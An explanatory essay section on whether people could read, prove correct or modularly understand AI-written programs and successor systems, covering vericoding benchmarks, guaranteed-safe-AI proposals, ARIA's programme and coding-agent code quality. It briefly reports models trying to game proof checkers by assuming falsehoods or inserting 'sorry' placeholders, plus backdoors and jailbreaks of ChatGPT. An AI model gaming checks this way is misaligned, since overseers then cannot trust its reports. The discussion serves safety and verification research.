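This is a rough estimate. Real code is repetitive, so a line conveys less than 320 bits. If it conveyed a quarter of that, the program would need 45 billion lines. Estimates of storage per parameter also vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrives at about 0.8 bits, which would mean 2.5 billion lines at 320 bits per line, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure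 to a trillion parameters is a long extrapolation.

The figure also measures how much a model can store, and its useful content may take up less. A program could be longer than this if it had to reproduce every quirk of the network, or much shorter if it only had to be equally useful. But the range is so far above what anyone could read that, even with a large error, nobody will read through a complete translation of a trillion-parameter model, however clear each line is.

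### Keeping the facts in a database

One reply is that most of this content may be facts, which could go in a database and leave only a small reasoning program to read. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise everything in Wikidata, a free database of facts about people, places and things. People can already search and correct those facts in Wikidata.

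The reply depends on how many lines are left without the facts. If facts made up 99% of the 11 billion lines, about 110 million would remain. For the reasoning program to be 100,000 lines, which a team could read, facts would have to make up about 99.999%.

A language model learns which phrasing sounds rude, how a joke works, and what a grammatically ambiguous sentence probably means. Much of what it learns is like this, neither a fact that fits in a database nor a step of reasoning. A program could store this knowledge as millions of small numerical preferences, but each would mean little by itself, so the database would be hard to understand for much the same reason as the weights. An understandable program is more feasible for a system that needs only part of what a large model knows, such as a controller or a scheduler, because the program can leave out the rest.

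### The lesson of expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program with about 600 rules, recommended antibiotics. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, grew to thousands of rules. These systems could be very good within a narrow field, but they did badly on cases their rules didn't cover, and large ones were expensive to maintain. They also depended on specialists putting their knowledge into words, and the part specialists could express is the human version of Tegmark's fraction.

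In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general lesson from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. If the pattern holds, readable programs may win on small problems and then lose to larger networks.

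Coding agents change part of the argument. *Learning Beyond Gradients*, an essay on programs that agents maintain, argues that many hand-written rules were useful but took too much work to maintain. An agent can keep reading the failures, editing the code and adding tests. In addition, Sutton objected to knowledge that people put in by hand, whereas Flash and the flow-control agents found their programs by search, which uses computing power in the way he recommends.

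People still add one requirement by hand, that the program be readable. If Sutton's lesson applies to that requirement too, the best agent-written programs will become harder to read as computing power grows. Maintenance by agents could speed this up. Developers of expert systems had to keep the number of rules manageable because people maintained them. An agent that can maintain ten million rules, some perhaps based on concepts that no person has, has much less reason to keep the number small enough for people to read.

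## Proving that a system is correct without understanding it

Nobody is going to read ten million rules, but people might not need to if they had a proof that the program following those rules does what it should. Such a proof holds even if no person can explain how the program works. Tegmark and Omohundro base much of their case for safe AI on this, because the proof also holds if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it.

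### Specification, proof and checker

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. It usually has preconditions, which the inputs must meet, and postconditions, which the output must then meet. One of the specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) is for adding two binary numbers. Each number is a list of digits with the units first, and a function called `str2int` turns the list into an ordinary whole number. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

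```
add(v1, v2) returns result
requires  v1 and v2 contain only 0s and 1s
ensures   result contains only 0s and 1s
ensures   str2int(result) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)
```

These lines define correct addition without describing how to add. The ripple adder satisfies them, and so would a program that nobody could follow. The lines also leave out things a user might care about. A program that put a thousand extra zeros at the end of every answer would pass, because zeros there don't change the number's value.

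A proof shows that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Testing can't show this for a program that adds any two numbers, because there are infinitely many pairs to try. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. According to Tegmark, a checker takes 300 lines of Python, which a person can read even if the program and its proof run to millions of lines. Users still have to trust the checker, its rules and the computer it runs on, but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

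### Seven multiplications

Tegmark compares finding a verified program to finding a needle in a haystack, where confirming that something is a needle is easy once you have it. A well-known method for multiplying matrices shows how large the difference can be. Take two grids of numbers, one with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the other with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product is a third grid:

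| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *ae* + *bg* | *af* + *bh* |
| Bottom | *ce* + *dg* | *cf* + *dh* |

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

*p*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)

*p*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*

*p*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)

*p*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)

*p*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*

*p*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)

*p*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

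The four entries are then *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇ (top left), *p*₃ + *p*₅ (top right), *p*₂ + *p*₄ (bottom left) and *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₆ (bottom right). To check the top right, expand the brackets:

*p*₃ + *p*₅ = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*

The top left expands to twelve terms, ten of which cancel to leave *ae* + *bg*. The other two entries work the same way, so anyone who knows school algebra can confirm the whole method in a few minutes.

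Finding it was much harder. Even if each bracket can only add, subtract or leave out each letter, there are 1,600 possible products (not counting those that differ only in sign) and about 5 billion billion ways to choose seven of them. The saving matters because the letters can also stand for grids. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 grids by splitting them into quarters ten times takes about 282 million multiplications with Strassen's method and 1.07 billion with the ordinary one.

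Expanding all the brackets shows that the method is right but reveals almost nothing about why seven products are enough. It doesn't show whether six would do (Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that they wouldn't) or how to find a similar shortcut for larger grids. Mathematicians have since explained the formulas in terms of symmetry, but the method was just as correct before they did.

### How often AI can supply the proof

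In vericoding, a person supplies a specification, and an AI writes both the program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. Most tasks require one function. Some require several that work together, such as functions for adding items to a heap and removing them (a heap stores items so the next in order is quick to find), with a proof that removing every item in turn gives a sorted list.

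The researchers tested nine language models in three languages. In Dafny, and in Verus, which checks Rust programs, an automatic solver does much of the proof, and the model adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof more closely. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
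|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The benchmark's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the right-hand column, which pools the results of nine models. Pooling is reasonable here because the checker identifies the correct answer, so a user can run all nine models and pay only for the extra computing. On most tests, pooling would be misleading because a user wouldn't know which of the nine answers to believe.

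The test software also rejected two kinds of cheating. In Dafny and Verus, a model can add an instruction to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. In Lean, it can write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Models could not rewrite the specification to make it easier to satisfy.

It's harder to guard against specifications that are weak to begin with. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare translated specifications with their originals, and they read samples themselves. About 9% of the successful solutions they inspected had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that was poorly translated from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they didn't prove what people had intended.

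AI models have improved quickly at the easier task of proving that an existing Dafny program is correct. The best model solved 68% of one set of problems in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% in the 2025 study. Tegmark gives the second figure as 96%, but that is the combined result of several models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 68% solved by a single model.

The vericoding rates also come from models that are now more than a year old. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the benchmark as its main broad test, alongside a harder test of completing Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proposed a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying it took 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians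 concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A model that can do that would probably score well above 27% in Lean.

Program size may be the more lasting limit. Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. A successor system would include far more code, although engineers can prove properties of its parts separately.

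### Guaranteed safe AI

A program can be correct and still do harm. For example, software that designs molecules exactly as specified could design a poison. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending proof from what a system outputs to what happens as a result. Their approach has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
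- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a warehouse robot, the world model might describe how quickly the robot can brake and how fast people walk. The specification might require the chance of hitting someone to stay below one in a billion per hour. The verifier would calculate whether the robot's controller meets that limit.

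The controller could be a trained network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee would still hold if the AI remained uninterpretable. However, they want the world model to be interpretable if possible, since people have to be able to trust it. The proposal therefore shifts the effort of understanding from the AI to the description of its surroundings, which is also complicated.

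The researchers rank world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The researchers rank specifications similarly, from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.

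Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model, and finding it without knowing the trigger would be cryptographically hard. Dalrymple and colleagues compare relying on testing to building bridges in the 1870s, before engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand. About a quarter of the bridges built that decade collapsed within ten years.

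### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics object that a proof about a model of a system applies to the real system only insofar as the model is accurate. Engineers working on the landing system of NASA's Perseverance rover used a formal tool to search part of its computer design exhaustively for errors. The search could rule out certain design faults, but not a torn parachute or a damaged transistor. A successful proof can therefore remove one source of risk and leave most others.

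The objection is strongest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't run without a proof of safety. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects in a human body, and a model detailed enough for that is far beyond current science. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that building one would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It favors using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

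Harm is also hard to specify. To prove that a program will never damage another computer on the internet, the specification would have to cover the bugs in every system the program could reach, including bugs nobody has found. For example, a request that is harmless to almost every computer might trigger an unknown bug in one old database server. Harm from a chatbot's advice is even harder to specify, because the effects depend on who acts on the advice and how, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

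Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification that provably holds in the model for *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula turns a proof about a model into a bound on what happens in the world, but someone has to estimate ε, and there would be little evidence for doing so with a new virus or a new kind of AI.

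For human behaviour, they suggest a world model that contains a range of things people might do, and a proof that covers all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but it can make the specification impossible to meet. For example, a car that must be safe against everything a pedestrian could possibly do might not be able to drive at all.

They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, the kind people worry about most, must be able to predict the world well. If so, accurate world models are possible. But this shows only that such a model could exist, perhaps in the AI's own weights, where it would be the black-box simulator at level 1. People would need an auditable version, so they would again have to extract a readable program from a network, and this program would have to cover much of the world.

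Their last reply is that every plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. This seems right, and it is a good reason to build such models, but writing the assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

Other researchers are trying to narrow the gap between models that predict well and models that people can analyze. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it at the same time, with a measurable error between the two. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that even with an accurate world model, mistakes can enter through the observations, the planning or later updates.

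### A change of plan at ARIA

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. A verified "gatekeeper" would stand between the AI and the world. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

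In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for the training went to the tools instead.

In May 2026 the new programme director, Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* and gave a second reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

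The critics' objections matter least in computer security, where the harm often takes place inside the software, so engineers can specify it. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a rule that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. In an American military research programme called HACMS, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much human labour that few organisations could afford them, but AI could reduce that labour.

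Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to audit very carefully. She also asks how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in use. A regulator might receive a valid proof about one version of a program while the company runs another.

### Computer proofs in mathematics

For fifty years, mathematicians have had proofs they can't fully read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two neighbouring regions may share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that none of these could occur in the smallest map that needed a fifth colour.

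No person could check all of that by hand, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem therefore meant relying on something like an experiment. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could confirm, which answered most doubts about its correctness. But the mathematician William Thurston had written in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and reflected people's wish to understand why it was true. Gonthier's proof made the theorem more certain, but it still worked through hundreds of cases.

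The same thing happened on a far larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and many of the proofs have versions in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in computer science, and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said the Riemann result would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal.

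Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that about half the results had come out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A proof checker catches sign errors, so wider use of Lean would help with those. But some of the 14 revisions changed the statements or hypotheses of the results, and a proof checker can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Bursuc and colleagues found the same weakness in 9% of their sample.

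Another complaint was that the work was hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is a second-hand report about one paper, which may just be badly written. But OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. People edited the Riemann paper to make it more readable, and the company released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It has promised better explanations in future and money for workshops on understanding the results.

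More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Some of the anger is about corporate power and credit, but the association also called for a return to a science centred on human understanding.

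Once Lean has confirmed a theorem, mathematicians can use it as a step in a new proof, even if nobody can follow the original argument. Adapting that argument to a different problem is much harder. Similarly, engineers could safely install a verified component of a successor system but might not be able to modify it.

### When understanding makes the proof shorter

It may not be possible to prove that a trained network is correct without understanding it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the workings of a language model look too messy to verify. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the link between proof and understanding in very small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

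Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. By studying the weights, they found that the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the list contains one 40 and three 39s, for example, the 40 gets about 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 39s combined.

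The researchers then wrote proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. One way to prove this is to run the network on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 17 million, which requires no understanding of the network. Other proofs use the explanation to group lists and avoid most of the computation.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
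| No explanation, every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and what each one does | 2 million | 70.2% |

Across 102 ways of constructing such proofs, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. The table also shows that the networks are right 99.9% of the time, but the shortest of these proofs guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantee is lower because the explanation used in the proof is not exact. The part it leaves out looks like noise, and the proof has to assume that this noise does as much damage as possible. For example, ten errors of size 1 that point in random directions typically add up to about 3, but a proof that can't rule out that they all point the same way has to allow for a total of 10.

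Explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, by turning the explanation into a proof and checking how short the proof is and how much it guarantees. A vague explanation would fail this test even if it sounded plausible. Two later groups have adopted the method.

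These transformers had only one layer, and leftover errors build up as they pass from one part of a network to the next. A language model has far too many possible inputs to run them all, so proving much about one would require a very accurate explanation of it. Somani's solver-checked circuit supports this, since he had to alter the model before he could verify even its choice of quotation marks.

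An AI that writes a program and its proof together avoids this problem. It can choose a structure that makes the proof manageable, and the people who rely on the program need only the checker. Something still has to understand the program well enough to construct the proof, but it doesn't have to be a person.

### What people could prove about a successor

How much people could prove about a successor depends on the layer and on the question.

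| Question | What a proof would need |
|---|---|
| Does the new training code compute the same result as the old code? | A specification of the result; feasible now for small pieces of code |
| Can the system send data to an unapproved address? | A model of the operating system and hardware it runs on |
| Is the trained network accurate on a stated set of inputs? | A run of every input, or a very accurate explanation of the network |
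| Will its advice harm anyone? | A definition of harm and a reliable model of the people who might use the advice |
| Why does it work better than its predecessor? | An explanation, which a proof of correctness doesn't have to contain |

The same limits apply to an AI that wants proofs about its own successor, although it might find them faster.

Proof is especially useful for the second question. People could keep a successor they don't understand inside a small, verified system that controls its network connections. This would protect only against what the specification forbids. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's Minesweeper program assumed that every board has ten mines. A proof that the program never makes an illegal move would not have revealed this mistake, because the rule about legal moves doesn't depend on the number of mines. Someone reading the code can find the mistake without having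 thought of it beforehand.

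## Why human engineers build in modules, and whether AI designers would

A person can read a Minesweeper program from beginning to end, but engineers learn a program of half a million lines one part at a time. They can do this because its programmers divided it into modules, parts with many connections inside them and few between them. Someone repairing the part of a web browser that draws text can mostly ignore the part that stores passwords. If AI designers also work in modules, people might be able to understand a successor system's code piece by piece. Whether AI designers will do so depends on why people use modules and how many of those reasons apply to an AI.

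### What modules do for people

People can think about only a few things at once. In a program of 100 parts where any part could affect any other, an engineer has 4,950 pairs to consider. Sorting the parts into ten modules of ten leaves 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, so someone working on one module has only 90 pairs to consider.

Large programs also need many authors. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that an organisation's designs copy its lines of communication. In one of his examples, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) written by five people ran in five stages, and another written by three people ran in three. Softpanorama, a website that reprints his article, cites a Harvard Business School study in which distributed teams tended to develop more modular products.

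A good division also limits how much code engineers must change when they revise a design decision. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways to divide a program that builds an alphabetical index. The obvious way gives each step, such as reading, rearranging or sorting the lines, its own module. But every step then depends on how the program stores lines in memory, so changing the storage format means changing nearly every module. Parnas instead designed each module to hide one decision from the others. If only one module depends on the storage format, an engineer can change the format without changing the other modules.

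Modules also reduce testing. Ten parts with ten possible states each have 10 billion combined states, but engineers who can test each part by itself need to test only 100. Engineers can also reuse a module in another program, and a repair to it then benefits every program that shares it.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a more general argument for building in stages. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings and a watchmaker stops to answer it, the unfinished assembly he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Hora loses a few parts at most when he is interrupted, but Tempus can lose nearly a whole watch.

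Let *q* be the chance that a step is not interrupted. To have *k* parts in place, a watchmaker must first have *k* − 1 in place and then add one more without interruption. On average it takes 1/*q* attempts to manage this, each starting from nothing, so the expected number of steps is

*S*ₖ = (*S*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/*q*

Starting from *S*₀ = 0, this gives, for an assembly of *n* parts,

*S*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *q*)

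If the phone interrupts one step in a hundred, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora makes 111 assemblies of ten, which take about 1,170 steps altogether. Tempus therefore needs about 1,970 times as many steps as Hora, though Simon put the ratio at about 4,000. In notes for an MIT course, *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, Saltzer (1996) traces the difference to a mistake by Simon, who compared the work lost per interruption instead of per completed assembly.

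The result depends heavily on *q*:

| Parts | *q* | Steps in one piece | Steps with subassemblies of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999 | about 220 million | about 111,000 |

If the watchmakers are interrupted once every 10,000 steps, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora spends 110 extra steps joining subassemblies. The two methods tie at about one interruption every 4,800 steps. But for a watch with 100,000 parts, even with only one interruption every 10,000 steps, building in one piece is again about 2,000 times slower. Greater reliability removes the need for modules only if designs stay the same size, and AI designers will probably attempt bigger ones.

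Reliability also changes the best size for a subassembly. When interruptions are rare, the formula puts it at roughly √(2/(1 − *q*)) parts, which is about 14 parts at *q* = 0.99 and about 140 at *q* = 0.9999. So a designer who loses track a hundred times less often should still use modules, but make them about ten times as large.

For a software designer, an interruption is anything that wipes out unfinished work, such as forgetting how it fits together or discovering a basic mistake late. Designers seldom lose everything, so the parable's exact numbers don't apply to them. The parable also omits some drawbacks of modules. Saltzer notes that a hierarchy may need more components or rule out a useful function, and that the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

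### Which reasons apply to an AI

An AI's working memory is much larger than a person's, but it is still limited. A language model can consider only the text in its context window. Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists a million-token window for one recent model, GLM-5.4. At about ten tokens per line, that would hold 100,000 lines of code. A program of half a million lines would need five such windows, and even when code fits in one window, the model may still miss some of the ways its parts interact.

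Dividing the work still matters because companies run many agents at once. Copies of a model share the same training but don't automatically know what the other copies are doing. Among 64 agents, there are 2,016 pairs that might need to coordinate. Agents can exchange messages faster than people can, but each message takes up space in a context window. Saltzer also describes how hierarchy helps with delegation, whether or not work gets interrupted. Nobody could centrally name every computer on the internet, so one authority hands out "edu", another hands out names within it, and so on. Clear boundaries help an agent delegate work to other agents in the same way.

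Testing is probably an AI's strongest reason to use modules. Fully testing a new way to train large models requires training a large model, which is slow no matter how capable the designer is. It is therefore worth checking each component separately first.

Parnas's reason for using modules looks weaker when the designer is an AI. Hiding a decision inside one module saves people from finding and changing code all over a program, but an agent can make such changes quickly. Reuse also matters less, because an agent that can write a new function in a minute may write another version instead of looking for the existing one. This causes problems later, when someone repairs one copy and misses the others.

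These reasons apply mostly to code. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights in a network together, and the work doesn't have to be divided among engineers, so there is no comparable pressure to split the network into parts that people can study separately.

### Evolution without a designer

Experiments with simulated evolution show that modules can appear even when no designer wants them. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved circuits with four inputs. One goal was to compute

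(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

When this goal stayed the same, the circuits that evolved generally had no clear modules. The researchers then alternated every 20 generations between this goal and a version with OR in place of AND. The circuits now evolved a separate module for each XOR and a part that combined the results, and they could adapt to each switch within a few generations. Switching between goals that had no subproblems in common didn't have this effect.

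The circuits separated what stayed the same from what changed, as Parnas argued engineers should, though no engineer designed them. A successor system that has to handle a series of related tasks might become modular for the same reason, but modularity is less useful when a search has one fixed target.

Penalising connections can also produce modules. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel image. Networks selected for both performance and fewer connections were much more modular than the tangled networks selected only for performance, and they adapted faster to new tasks. Many also handled the two sides separately.

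These results give some support to Pope's expectation that self-optimising systems would develop specialised parts. They also suggest that developers could make weights more modular by penalising connections during training. But the networks were tiny, and their tasks had obvious subproblems. A large network might divide its work into parts that people have no names for.

### How agents organise their own code

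Coding agents provide more direct evidence, since they already write large programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to keep extending their own code. In each of 36 problems, with 196 stages in all, an agent writes a program and then receives several rounds of new requirements. The requirements specify what the program must do but leave its internal structure to the agent. At each stage the agent can see its existing code but not its earlier conversation, so it has lost much of what it knew, as Simon's watchmakers lost unfinished work when the phone rang.

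In one problem, an agent has to write a tool that searches source code. At first the tool has to handle only Python, but later stages add five more languages. The agent will have a lot to rewrite if it has spread its assumptions about Python throughout the program, but if it has kept them in a module, as Parnas would advise, it can add another module for each language.

The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity was in a few complicated functions, which they called erosion. They gave each function a mass:

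mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent routes through the function, which grows with each branch. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, also have a combined mass of 200, so a program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5. The researchers also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

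| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source Python projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All agents | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bloated code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the open-source projects' histories. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a person would probably have written one helper function. Duplicated code increased by an average of 96% between the start and end of a problem. Duplication varies by model, however, and the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which funded the benchmark, lists it at 4.7% of lines for GPT-5.5.

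The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because many of the open-source projects have had years of maintenance, while the agents wrote new programs under a prompt that asked them only to solve the problem. When asked, GPT-5.5 could write code with less erosion than the average open-source project (last row of the table), but it then passed every test at only 18 of the 196 stages, down from 29. Another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, also wrote less eroded code when asked, and it passed as many stages as before. Programs written under such prompts started with better structure, but in most cases the structure still got worse as the agents extended the programs.

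Newer, more capable models didn't always write better-structured code. Erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best agents do now.

Agents do spend some effort on structure. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 cases in which agents refactored Java code, or reorganised it without changing what it does. Refactoring was an explicit aim of 26.1% of the agents' commits (saved sets of changes). But the refactoring did not consistently reduce the number of known design problems, and the study found that agents mostly tidied code locally and were not yet good at reorganising a whole program.

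### Whether agents need good structure

If agents work better on well-organised code, a capable designer has a reason to produce it even when no person will read it. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) had language models refactor programs and then tested whether the programs still worked. It graded the original code with CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for people to maintain.

| Model | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
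|---|---|---|
| GPT | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.2% | 16.0% |

All the medium-sized models did significantly better on healthy code. Sonnet, which broke the fewest programs of these three, had the smallest gap, which could be due to chance. Stronger models may depend less on good structure, but Sonnet attempted only a fifth as many programs as the other two, so a real difference would have been harder to detect.

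Poor structure can cost money even if it causes no mistakes. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 sets of changes written by agents. Unhealthy code took more tokens to review, and an agent uses those extra tokens every time it reads the code. The extra token use was associated with large files that had mostly unrelated contents. The study can't show that splitting up those files would save all the extra tokens, but it does suggest that code which suits human maintainers also takes agents fewer tokens to review.

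The agents in *SlopCodeBench* had the same reason to keep their code well structured, since they had to extend it themselves. Their cost per stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, partly because the programs grew, yet they mostly let the structure deteriorate. The cost of extending code later affects how a designer writes it now only if the designer anticipates that cost or has been trained on it.

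### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The rewriting of Bun is a much larger example, and modules were clearly useful to the agents there. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, and that the AI translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

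At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When Sumner first started them on all 1,448 files, they began to undo each other's work within two minutes. He banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. He also banned slow commands, including the one that checks whether the code compiles. For most of the work, each agent worked on a particular file or error, and two others reviewed the result without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

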